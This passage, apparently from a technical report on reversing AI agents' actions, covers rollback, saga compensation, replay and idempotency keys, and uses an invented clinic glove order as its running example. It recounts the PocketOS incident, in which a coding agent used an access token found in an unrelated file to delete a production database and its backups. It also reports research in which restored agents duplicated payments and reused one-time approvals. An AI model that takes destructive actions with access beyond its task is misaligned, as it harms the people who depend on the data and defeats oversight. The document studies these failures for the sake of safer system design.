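| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
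| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

In the fourth scenario the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it did not apply the agent's edit. This was the case in 12 of the 48 observations, leaving 36 with an edit to undo. The files differed only in character set and line endings, so the results show how each method works but not how often rollback succeeds in practice.

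Restoring the whole snapshot destroyed legitimate work in all eight cases that contained any. In each case, the restored file matched the starting state byte for byte, so a program that compared it with the saved copy would have reported complete success. A rollback test therefore has to check separately that later work survived.

The same problem occurred in a SQLite test. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the test then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deleted the user's row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A guard that first checked for later changes left both the table and the row in place.

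The Git tests undid the agent's commit with a "soft reset", a common method that moves the project's history back one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had added another commit after it, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on disk, so somebody could repair the mistake. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest before resetting prevented it.

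The soft reset also failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the operation that joins two lines of development. The reset restored the history and the files, but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Git would then record the developer's next commit as an ordinary one, without noting that it joined the two lines. The restoration was incomplete even when no later work was at risk, and few people would think to check for the missing markers.

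In all these tests the writers took turns, so none covered a colleague saving the file between the guard's check and the restoration. The conditional update in SQLite is safer in this respect because the database checks the old value and writes the new one in a single operation.

A rollback does less harm if it keeps the state it replaces. When a customer of the hosting company Railway restores a backup, the company attaches a new storage volume and keeps the old one detached, according to Railway's *Backups*, so data added since the backup survives and can be copied across. Replit lets users roll forward again to a later checkpoint. These features make a mistaken rollback reversible, but somebody still has to notice that work is missing.

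### Restoring the clinic's spreadsheet

The clinic's spreadsheet calls for a three-way merge, cell by cell. For each cell c, let b(c) be the value before the agent's edit, a(c) the value the agent left, and n(c) the value now. The restored value r(c) is then

- n(c), if a(c) = b(c), because the agent did not change the cell;
- b(c), if a(c) ≠ b(c) and n(c) = a(c), because only the agent changed it;
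- for a person to decide in every other case.

With some invented entries, the row for gloves comes out as follows:

| Cell | Before the agent | After the agent | At the veto | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A | B | B | A |
| Price per box | $8 | $7 | $7 | $8 |
| Boxes per month | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Delivery day | Monday | Thursday | Friday | A person decides |

Writing back the old copy of the sheet would have returned the order to 40 boxes and lost the colleague's change. The merge keeps that change, but the result may still be wrong. Perhaps the colleague ordered 50 boxes because the price had fallen to $7, for a monthly bill of $350. The merged row costs $400 a month, a total nobody chose. Lyu and colleagues raise a similar objection to merging code line by line, since two edits with no textual conflict can combine into a program that does not compile. So the colleague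 should check the merged row even where the rule detects no conflict.

The restored row would also be wrong for a time. It lists supplier A at its old price, but the standing order remains cancelled until supplier A reinstates it. Anyone who read the sheet before then would wrongly expect gloves to arrive. The clinic could mark the row as unconfirmed until supplier A reinstates the order.

### Cascading rollback

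The colleague's 50 boxes are a small example of what database theory calls *cascading rollback*. Suppose one transaction changes a price and a second uses the new price to calculate an order. If the database undoes the first transaction, the order rests on a price that officially never existed, so the database must also undo the second transaction and any later one that relied on it. It can't do this if the second transaction has already committed. Databases usually avoid the problem by hiding uncommitted changes from other users. Agents that work directly on shared files and live systems don't have this protection, so other people and agents can rely on a change as soon as it happens.

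CoAgent replaces the automatic cascade with a notice. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents working on a live group of servers. A faulty update has left three services running the wrong software version, and agent A repairs them. Before A repairs one of them, agent B copies that service's settings to create a test version. Both agents report success, but the test version still contains the fault. CoAgent tracks which agent has read which value. When A's repair changes a value that B has read, B receives a notice and decides which of its steps depended on the old value. Here, one command corrects the test version, and B keeps the rest of its work.

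With this selective repair, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and finished 1.4 times as fast, on ten tasks designed to make agents conflict. A conventional method that discards an agent's whole task after a conflict was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Selective repair requires the agent to judge correctly whether a change matters, and a low-cost model got this wrong in 5% of trials.

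Repairs can also set off further repairs. If one agent must keep x at half of y while another must keep y at half of x, each correction invalidates the other and the agents never finish. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents in a fixed order and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones.

The method depends on a complete record of who read what. CoAgent can keep one because every agent action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes. People don't work through such tools, so no program has a record that the clinic's colleague looked at the price before changing the quantity, or that a nurse gave away a box of gloves after reading the email. Somebody has to ask them, or at least tell them what has changed, which is why Replit advises users to inform their collaborators about rollbacks.

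Rollback cannot repair some consequences. In Wang and Qi's experiment, the changed instructions altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks while they were in force, over and above normal variation. Restoring the old instructions fixed the agent's later behaviour but did not change those outcomes. Some were worse and others better, so even a full list of the affected customers would not show who needed a remedy. The more people have relied on a change, the stronger the case for forward completion, which means leaving the change in place and amending it.

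### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's data and the backups for restoring it. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups, which Crane says Railway kept in the same volume.

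PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars they had booked since that backup was made, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. As with the clinic's sheet, the rollback returned the database to an earlier date but not the systems around it. Stripe, PocketOS's payment service, was still billing firms that had signed up recently and were missing from the restored database.

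Reports about the outcome conflict, largely because Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Anyone who relies on that post alone will conclude that three months of data were lost. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data". So PocketOS got its database back after about three days. The evidence that the recovery was complete comes mainly from Railway, though Crane's announcement is consistent with it.

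The two sides still differ about the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to them in a way that made them "look unavailable" to the customer, and Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. In December 2026, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. On either account, only Railway could restore a recent copy of PocketOS's data.

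By 27 April, PocketOS had been running on the old backup for a weekend, and its customers had presumably entered new bookings. Simply restoring Friday's database would have erased them. Abdelwahab does not describe how anyone combined the two sets of data.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's design made the broadest one the easiest to get. Both accounts imply that one credential could delete both the data and the customer's backups, and a backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it.

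A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel, but deletions requested by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. The company knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion made this way on 13 April was immediate and permanent. Wang and colleagues conclude from their 695 incidents that what people can undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the model. PocketOS fits that conclusion closely, because the same agent's deletion would have been recoverable through the website.

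After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups, so deleting a volume is now effectively a staged effect for two days. The delay does not cover data deleted by commands inside a database. On the same forum, docrocket-mad asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a database command had wiped a company's bookings and financial records. Someone replied that this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the volume itself. A command inside the database empties it but leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore. Two days is also short for a late veto. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before an overseer reviews the work on Monday.

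## Compensation and the saga pattern

The two suppliers control the clinic's standing order and its deposit, so rollback can't undo either and both need compensation. In their survey of the theory, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace distinguish compensation from rollback by the traces each leaves. A perfect rollback leaves no evidence of the action or its reversal, while a compensation leaves both on record. A bank account that sent $6,000 and got it back has a different history from one that never moved the money, even if nobody charged a fee.

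Database researchers worked out much of this theory in the 1980s and 1990s, for tasks that take too long to run as a single transaction. An agent's tasks are often too long as well.

### Why a long task can't be one transaction

A database usually isolates a transaction by locking the records it touches until the transaction commits, and anyone else who needs those records has to wait. This works well for transactions that take milliseconds. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) is about transactions that last for hours or days, for example because they pause for a user's input.

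Long transactions delay other transactions that need the same records. They also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. Garcia-Molina and Salem cite an earlier analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the number of records a transaction uses would cause sixteen times as many deadlocks. A long transaction is also more likely to be running when the system crashes.

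A better locking method would not help much, because under any method that keeps the long transaction indivisible, another transaction that needs the same records can't commit until the long one does. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore give up indivisibility for tasks that can do without it. One of their examples is a purchase order, which involves updating the inventory, notifying the accountants and printing a shipping order. They point out that nobody locks a real warehouse until a purchase order has gone through. Similarly, the clinic's agent could not lock supplier B's stock overnight while it waited for the manager.

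### The saga guarantee

A *saga* is a long task split into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits separately, and other people's transactions can run in between. The programmer pairs each step Ti with a compensation Ci. The last step needs none if its commit also ends the saga. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run: either

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, for some j with 0 ≤ j < n,

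T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and gives up after booking three. The system cancels the three bookings, starting with the latest. Each compensation subtracts one from the flight's current number of reservations. Writing back the old number would erase later bookings, just as restoring a whole snapshot erases later edits.

The design has a place for vetoes as well as failures, because a program can cancel a saga deliberately with an "abort-saga" command. If the command arrives halfway through T3, the system does the following:

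1. It records the command in its log.
2. It rolls back the unfinished T3, using the saved old values.
3. It runs C2 and then C1, and logs each one.

If the system crashes during this work, the log shows which compensations still have to run. A program cannot abort a compensation that has started.

The guarantee covers which operations run, but not whether the result is acceptable, which depends on how good the compensations are. It also ends with the saga, since the 1987 design takes no further action once the log shows that the saga finished. Like CoAgent's saved copies, it therefore doesn't help when finished work is vetoed. Colombo and Pace found that some formal languages for compensation discard the stored compensations when a task completes, while others keep them. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, lists a customer's request to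 cancel a completed operation as one of two triggers for compensation. SagaLLM and RAC apply the saga pattern to the tool calls of AI agents.

### What other people see in the meantime

Sagas lack isolation because each step commits before the whole task is done, so other people can see and use intermediate results. For example, a saga may book the last seat on a flight, and a traveller who finds the flight full may buy a train ticket instead. If the saga later cancels the booking, the compensation frees the seat but does not reverse the traveller's train purchase.

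Careful design can make intermediate results less misleading. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a task that withdraws money from one account, holds the amount in its own memory, and later pays it into another account. An audit between the two steps would find money missing. If the first step also records the amount in a table of funds in transit, the audit can account for the money. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* recommends a similar device, a semantic lock, which signals to other programs that an update is in progress.

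The purchasing agent could have entered "switch to B pending" in the clinic's spreadsheet instead of "B". The colleague would then have known, before ordering 50 boxes, that the $7 price was not settled. But such a marker does not stop people from acting.

### When a compensation is sound

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) defined a correct compensation by its effect on the people who relied on the original action. As Colombo and Pace summarise the definition, a compensation is *sound* if the work that depended on the action turns out exactly as it would have if the action had never happened. Let T be the action, T′ its compensation and D the dependent work, each treated as a function that changes the state s. Soundness then requires

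T′(D(T(s))) = D(s).

This holds whenever T′ exactly cancels T and D *commutes* with T, meaning D and T give the same result in either order. Then D(T(s)) = T(D(s)), so T′(D(T(s))) = T′(T(D(s))) = D(s).

For example, suppose an order stands at 20 boxes. An agent adds 10, a colleague then changes the order, and the compensation subtracts 10:

| Colleague's change | Without the agent | With the agent and the compensation | Sound? |
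|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 boxes | 20 → 25 | 20 → 30 → 35 → 25 | Yes |
| Double the order | 20 → 40 | 20 → 30 → 60 → 50 | No |

Adding 5 commutes with adding 10, but doubling does not. In the second row, the colleague doubled the agent's 10 boxes along with the rest, so subtracting 10 leaves 10 too many.

Operations that commute in theory may stop commuting when a limit applies. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) discusses a transfer of $100 into an account whose balance must not fall below zero. If the holder spends the money before the transfer is reversed, taking back the $100 would break that rule, so the deposit cannot be reliably compensated. The withdrawal from the sending account can be, because a bank account usually has no upper limit and can always accept the money back. The clinic's account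 can likewise always accept a refund, so any difficulty will be on supplier B's side.

Zhang and colleagues also show how a compensation can do what its programmer intended and still leave an error. Three values start at a = 5, b = 5 and c = 4, and a and b must stay above c. One task lowers b to 4 and is about to lower c to 3. Before it does, a second task copies b into a, which becomes 4. The first task then fails, and its compensation restores b to 5. Now a and c are both 4, which breaks the rule, because the compensation could not detect that the second task had copied b's interim value.

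To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues bar other coordinated tasks from reading or changing anything a compensable step has written until the step's own task decides to keep the step or compensates for it. They acknowledge that some tasks will have to wait, which brings back part of the delay sagas were meant to avoid. The rule is also hard to apply outside a database, since the clinic can't stop 40 people from acting on an email they have already read.

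### Compensable, pivot and retriable steps

Some steps have no usable compensation at all. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a model in 1990 that allows such steps in the same task as compensable ones. Their model belongs to a line of work on *flexible transactions*, which can complete in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues sort the steps of such a task into three kinds:

- A *compensable* step has effects that a further transaction can cancel, in substance if not exactly, after the step commits.
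- A *retriable* step is sure to succeed if the system repeats it often enough.
- A *pivot* is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the buyer can't return and which may also be sold out.

The compensable steps should commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If a step fails before the pivot, the system can compensate for the completed steps, and if one fails afterwards, it can keep retrying until the task is complete. In any other order, a task can get stuck. For example, if a traveller buys a non-refundable ticket first and then can't pay for a hotel, the trip can't go ahead, and cancelling it means losing the price of the ticket.

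Alternatives make the later steps safer. In a travel example from Zhang and colleagues, the customer prefers a rental car at the destination but will accept a limousine to the hotel, so a shortage of rental cars does not put the ticket at risk. *Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (1994) precisely defines the matching guarantee, *semi-atomicity*, under which either one acceptable version of the task commits and the system undoes any steps outside it, or no partial effects remain.

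Microsoft uses the term "pivot" more loosely, for any point of no return. The pivot can be an irreversible step, the last compensable step or the first retriable one, so the developer has some choice about where it falls. Microsoft advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

The clinic's agent ignored this ordering. The contract with supplier B is the natural pivot, since the clinic can't freely leave it and supplier B might decline to sign. The deposit is compensable. The other three steps (cancelling the order with supplier A, editing the spreadsheet and emailing the staff) are retriable, provided that supplier A has to accept a cancellation. A safer order would therefore have been:

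1. Pay the deposit.
2. Sign the contract.
3. Cancel the standing order with supplier A.
4. Edit the spreadsheet.
5. Email the staff.

If the manager had vetoed the switch just before the signature, as in the original case, the agent would have only paid the deposit. Compensation would have cost $300, the standing order would still be in place, and nobody would have received a misleading email. The disadvantage is that both suppliers might deliver for a few weeks, but the extra gloves can be stored.

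The classification is weak on vetoes because it sorts steps by whether they can fail, not by whether anyone still wants them. An email is retriable, so it goes after the pivot, where the rule is to continue to the end. That rule makes sense if the mail server is down, but if the manager rejects supplier B an hour after the signature, sending the announcement anyway would make things worse. The clinic would have to finish the task in some amended form.

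Garcia-Molina and Salem mention a way to avoid writing compensations. If the system can always resume an interrupted task and nobody is allowed to cancel it, completed steps never have to be undone. This might suit a bank that calculates interest on every account, but it doesn't work for an agent whose overseer must be able to overrule it.

### What a compensation needs in practice

A database can roll back a transaction by restoring the old values, whatever the transaction was for. A compensation is a program that needs its own inputs. In the 1987 design, each step registers the name of its compensation and the necessary parameters when it commits. The system must also keep a reliable copy of the compensation's code, because a crash that destroyed the code would make the saga impossible to cancel. Recovering the clinic's deposit requires the payment number, the amount, the refund terms and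 the deadline. Reinstating the standing order requires the glove sizes, quantities, delivery days and price. A log entry such as "standing order cancelled" contains none of these details, and the agent may no longer be able to look them up once supplier A has closed the order.

Compensations must also be safe to repeat. If the refund request times out, somebody may have to send it again. Microsoft recommends making every compensation *idempotent*, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Refund payment 118" is idempotent if supplier B refunds each payment only once, but "send the clinic $5,700" is not. A repeated request to supplier A could set up two standing orders. An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service detect a repeat, would prevent this if supplier A's system supports one. The software should also record its progress so it can resume an interrupted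 compensation where it stopped.

Some compensations will fail no matter how often the system retries them. Garcia-Molina and Salem consider a buggy compensation that leaves the saga unable to finish or cancel. One remedy is to write an alternative in advance that achieves the same result differently. The other is to have a programmer fix the bug by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. They add that a stuck saga holds no locks, so the repair delays nobody else.

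The clinic keeps using up its gloves while somebody finds out why supplier A has not replied. A half-compensated task may leave it worse off than either the original plan or its complete reversal, so an alternative prepared in advance is more useful here than in a database. For instance, if supplier A refuses, the clinic could place a one-month order with any supplier that has stock. Microsoft recommends that software alert a person when it can't complete a compensation, and include detailed reasons for the failure.

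Finally, somebody has to record any loss that compensation doesn't recover. Microsoft gives the example of a cancelled flight that is only partly refunded. If the log entry for the glove order is just "refund succeeded", the missing $300 will later appear as an unexplained difference in the accounts. The entry should give the amount recovered, the amount lost and the person or budget that bears the loss. A *recovery manager*, which is ordinary program code separate from the agent, can keep this record as it carries out each compensation.

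### Compensating for the glove order

The residue on the deposit is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300. The other residues are harder to express in money:

| Step | Compensation | Residue | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the spreadsheet | Remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's | A merged row that needs checking | The colleague |
| 2. Cancel the standing order | Ask supplier A to reinstate it | Days without an order, and possibly a higher price | The clinic, and supplier A's staff |
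| 3. Pay the deposit | Claim the refund | $300 | The clinic |
| 4. Email 40 members of staff | Send a correction | Two messages to read, and anything people did after the first | The staff |

The $300 fee may not be the largest cost. If supplier A takes the clinic back at $8.50 a box instead of $8, a clinic buying 50 boxes a month pays an extra $300 over a year (50 × $0.50 × 12), as much as the fee.

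The veto came after step 4, so the saga guarantee requires C4, C3, C2 and C1, in that order. The first is an email telling the staff that the clinic is staying with supplier A, although supplier A has not yet agreed. The next claims the refund, which ends the arrangement with supplier B. Supplier A is asked to resume deliveries only after that. If supplier A refuses, the clinic has no supplier and has sent its staff a second incorrect message.

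Even if supplier A agrees, the order of the steps can leave the clinic without gloves. Suppose the clinic has enough for six days, the refund takes five days, supplier A needs two days to resume deliveries, and each compensation starts only when the previous one finishes. If the clinic seeks the refund first, deliveries resume on day 7, a day after the gloves run out. If it contacts supplier A first, deliveries resume on day 2 and the refund arrives on day 7.

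Reverse order is a sensible default because a later step often depends on an earlier one. In an example from Colombo and Pace, an online bookshop takes books out of stock and packs them. If the order is cancelled, staff must unpack the books before returning them to stock. The 1987 rule applies reverse order to all steps that ran one after another, even if they didn't depend on each other. In the clinic's case, supplier A can resume deliveries without waiting for the refund. Microsoft notes that compensations need not run in exact reverse, and suggests starting with the data where inconsistency would do the most harm. By the same reasoning, the clinic should start with its glove supply, then claim the refund and correct the spreadsheet, and email the staff once the outcome is certain.

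This order also assumes that the clinic can pay supplier A before the $5,700 comes back, that supplier B's refund offer will stay open while supplier A decides, and that the manager wants supplier A back, which the veto alone does not establish. If the refund offer expires tomorrow, waiting for supplier A could cost the clinic $5,700, but claiming the refund today gives up supplier B before supplier A has agreed. The choice depends on how badly the clinic needs gloves next week, so a person should make it. Microsoft similarly advises that when a hotel is full, the traveller rather than the booking system should decide whether to cancel the flights.

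### Does compensation restore an acceptable state?

The argument for compensating after a late veto has four premises:

1. Each effect has an inverse, at least an approximate one.
2. The inverse still works at the time of the veto.
3. The people or organisations needed to carry it out cooperate.
4. Whoever bears the residue finds it acceptable.

If all four hold, compensation leaves the people involved in a state they can accept, though not the one they started from.

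**An inverse exists.** Garcia-Molina and Salem are fairly optimistic about this premise, citing database researcher Jim Gray's observation that applications often already contain matching pairs of operations, such as making and cancelling a reservation. They note that even a letter has a compensation of sorts, a second letter explaining the problem, but that a fired missile may have none. *Compensating Transactions*, a University of Washington course slide, recommends a compensation for every type of transaction but lists cancelling a contract as one without a complete compensation. Step 2 of the glove order comes close to that case. If Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels are roughly right, the premise holds less often for AI agents, because most of the tools with effects fell outside the restorable and compensable classes.

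How often the premise holds also depends on what counts as an inverse. Vaz and Ferreira (2012), in *On the analysis of compensation correctness*, leave this to the programmer, who lists the sequences of actions that would compensate for each important interaction. Software can then check whether a design always produces one of the listed sequences, which helps catch errors such as a missing refund. But the programmer writes the list before anyone knows what the overseer will object to, and a correction email that suits a change of price may not be appropriate when a manager suspects supplier B of fraud.

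The saga pattern assumes that compensation will still work when it is needed. This becomes less likely with time, as refund offers expire and other people build on the agent's changes. Soundness gives a test for the second problem, but only if somebody knows what those people did, and software has no record of much of it. Microsoft suggests rereading values before changing them, which at least catches changes the software can observe.

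Compensation theory has the least to offer when the counterparty may not cooperate, because it mostly assumes cooperation. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensation will succeed if the system keeps retrying, and Colombo and Pace observe that all the accounts of correctness they review assume success. This is reasonable for a database, which normally accepts a valid update, but Supplier A can refuse the clinic's business every time the clinic asks.

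Gray (1981) compared transactions to contracts, which a court can annul only if they were illegal when made. Anyone who regrets a legal one needs further transactions to adjust it, and may have to go to court. In the clinic example, supplier B agreed in advance to release the clinic for 5%, so it must cooperate at a known price, but supplier A promised nothing. If the agent had obtained the right to resume supplier A's order within 14 days of cancelling it, step 2 would have been compensable too. An agent can therefore do a good deal to make this premise true, but only before it acts.

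**The residue is acceptable.** Korth, Levy and Silberschatz set the strictest standard, which requires the work of people who relied on the action to turn out as if the action had never happened. The glove order fails this standard if even one person acted on the email. Colombo and Pace also describe a looser standard, which requires only that the final state be equivalent to the original under a chosen definition. The mathematics works for any definition of "equivalent", so somebody has to decide which differences don't matter.

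The manager can probably make that decision about the $300, since it is the clinic's money. It is less clear that the manager can decide for supplier A's staff, who have to set up the same order twice, or for a nurse who gave away gloves after reading the email and now has to find more. Even the $300 may be a problem if it comes out of a ward's budget and nobody has asked the ward.

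## Replay and forward completion

Rollback and compensation both lead back towards the starting point. The clinic will still need gloves next month, though, so somebody has to carry the task on in some form. Developers loosely use the word "retry" for at least four ways of doing this:

- *Repeating a call* means sending one request again because no clear answer came back, as when the payment to supplier B times out.
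- *Replaying a history* means giving a restarted program the results it recorded before a crash, so that it gets back to where it was without acting twice.
- *Rerunning from a saved point* means returning the agent to an earlier stage and letting it plan again, this time with the veto in its instructions.
- *Forward completion* keeps the finished steps and amends the rest.

Repeating a call and replaying a history both carry out the original decision. When the manager vetoes that decision, only a rerun or forward completion can address the objection. A rerun still needs the safeguards developed for repeated calls, because it may pay a deposit that the first run already paid.

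### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system whose operator could correct a past mistake and keep what users had done since. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server loses mail for a day. Restoring yesterday's backup removes the faulty filter, but it also loses the rest of the day's mail. Their system takes three steps instead:

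1. *Rewind* restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. *Repair* lets the operator change anything, such as the filter's settings.
3. *Replay* runs the users' later actions and the incoming mail through the repaired server.

Replay works because the system logs what people asked for. When a user deletes a message, the log records the delete request and the message's permanent identifier. Replaying a record of the bytes that changed on disk would bring the old fault back. The logging software sits in front of the mail server, so it also captures messages that a misconfigured server rejects.

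Some users will already have seen results that the repair changes, so the system records what it showed each user and compares that record with the replayed version. It ignores differences that nobody saw, since most of them are improvements. If a message that a user has read disappears or changes, the system sends the user an explanation. If a replayed action needs a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute under "Lost&Found". It also cancels some later actions that may have depended on the old content. For example, a user who deleted a message after reading it might not have deleted the corrected version, so the system keeps the message and tells the user.

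The system handles rejected mail differently because the sender is outside it. The sender immediately receives a notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the fault in that time, replay delivers the message. After the server sends the final rejection, replay no longer delivers the message, because the sender may have responded in some other way.

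The prototype was slow. With 10,000 simulated users, it took almost ten minutes to rewind, and replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic, so replaying eight hours of peak traffic would take about six hours. Brown and Patterson measured speed and storage but had not yet tested whether the tool helped human operators.

Replay can handle a case that compensation can't. If an agent adds 10 boxes to an order of 20 and a colleague then doubles the order, rewinding to 20 and replaying the doubling gives the correct total of 40. The log must record the colleague's change as "double the order", because replaying "set the order to 60" would bring back the agent's mistake.

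The method suits the colleague's work better than the agent's, because Brown and Patterson assumed that users' requests were sound and that the server might have mishandled them. In the glove order, the colleague's requests should be replayed, but the manager rejected the agent's requests, so the agent has to decide again.

### Durable execution and the model's changing answers

*Durable execution* software logs each step of a long program so that the program can survive crashes. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Temporal, one such system, and crashes just after paying the deposit. Temporal can restart the program from the first line. When the program reaches the payment, Temporal finds it in the log and returns the recorded receipt instead of paying again. Every logged step is handled this way, and the program then carries out the remaining steps normally. Restate's *Key Concepts* describes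 the same method, with an example in which a receipt fails to send and the retry skips the completed payment.

The program must request the same steps in the same order each time, or its requests will not match the log. Programmers call such a program *deterministic*. A program may take a different path the second time if its next step depends on the clock or a random number. The same can happen if the step depends on a language model's output, since the same prompt can produce a different answer.

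Temporal keeps model calls out of the deterministic part and logs their answers like any other result. In an example from Temporal (2025), a travel-booking agent crashes after booking flights to Whistler, Canada. When it restarts, it gets its earlier answer back from the log and goes on to look for hotels in Whistler. Without the log, it might book flights to Japan as well.

Replaying the log works for crashes, where the aim is to preserve earlier decisions. After a veto, replaying every recorded answer would reproduce the rejected plan, so someone has to cut the log at some point and have the model generate new answers from there.

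Temporal's *Events and Event History* defines a reset as ending the current run and starting a new one with the log copied up to a chosen point. Restate's *Restart invocation as new* describes a similar function for finished runs, although Restate doesn't support it for what it calls workflows. Cutting the log doesn't undo the effects of the later steps. If the clinic resets to just before step 3, the new run has no record of the $6,000 deposit, so an agent that still considers supplier B the best choice may pay it again.

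A reset, like restoring a saved conversation, can also lose the veto. Temporal makes copying external messages from the original run optional, and Mistral's *Resetting Workflows* describes a setting that skips messages received after the reset point. If the manager's objection arrived as such a message, the agent could start again without it. Mistral requires whoever orders the reset to give a reason, which is logged, but the agent also needs that reason in its instructions.

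Many agents run on frameworks with their own checkpoints, and these frameworks differ in what they repeat when they resume. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found no two that behaved alike. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without rerunning completed work, but in the tests it repeated completed steps that had outside effects. The makers of LlamaIndex Workflows disclose that it repeats part of a step and tell developers to make that part safe to repeat.

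A fault in a third framework, LangGraph, could cause a veto to be ignored. When a tester returned to a saved pause and gave a different answer, LangGraph stored the new answer but never used it. If a manager went back to an approval and changed "yes" to "no", the task could therefore still proceed on the "yes".

### Idempotency keys in a rerun

An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if both requests carry the same key. If the clinic's software resends its request with the key "glove-deposit-1", the payment service returns the stored result of the first request.

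The payment company Stripe sets two limits on this in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. A repeated key with different details produces an error, and a key can disappear from the system once it is at least 24 hours old, after which the same key starts a new request. Under these rules, a rerun of the glove order could go as follows:

| What the rerun sends | What the payment service does |
|---|---|
| The old key, $6,000 | Returns the first receipt and pays nothing |
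| The old key, $5,900 | Reports an error |
| A new key, $6,000 | Pays a second deposit |
| The old key, $6,000, after the service has deleted it | Pays a second deposit |
| The old key, $6,000, soon after supplier B has refunded the first deposit | Returns the first receipt and pays nothing |

In the last row, the key blocks a payment that the clinic may want. If the manager negotiates better terms and approves a new deposit, but the agent reuses the old key, it will get a receipt for money that supplier B has already returned. A key should therefore identify one intended payment, and a newly authorised payment needs a new key.

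Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends that developers who still have no result after 24 hours stop retrying and find out what happened to the original request. A late veto may easily come after that limit.

Agents use keys well when they remember the original request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks involving payments, emails and other services, most of them with an injected fault. When a service had completed a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, but they duplicated it in 56% of cases when the request was still on its way, because a check finds nothing until the request arrives.

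Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless the longest possible delay is known, because an agent that checks and finds nothing can't tell whether its first request was lost or is only delayed. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking completed 84% of tasks without duplicates, compared with 92% for agents that could attach a key to every request.

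Offering keys on every request that could otherwise be duplicated cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across a wider set of faults. When a request was delayed, none of the 432 retries that reused its original key caused a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice.

A rerun agent may not have the original key to reuse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restored an agent to a point just before a payment that had already gone through. The restored agent rewrote the request with a different reference number, and the simulated bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten restored runs and in none of ten runs without a restore. Ten runs with one model, Qwen3-32B, are not many, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being careless, because the agent had no memory of its first reference number and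 nothing else supplied it.

Restoring an agent can also bring back a one-time approval that it has already used. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the receiving service checked only that it was genuine, but the service refused them when it kept a list of used approvals.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would keep a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible call the agent makes. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with that record. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show the call's intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the intention matched, ACRFence would return the recorded result; otherwise, it would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of the task. If the agent was about to reuse an approval, ACRFence would warn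 it before it made the call.

ACRFence has not been built, so there are no results for it, and the comparing model could make mistakes. The design would also need to record compensations. Otherwise, it could return an old receipt after a refund, which is the same error as in the last row of the table.

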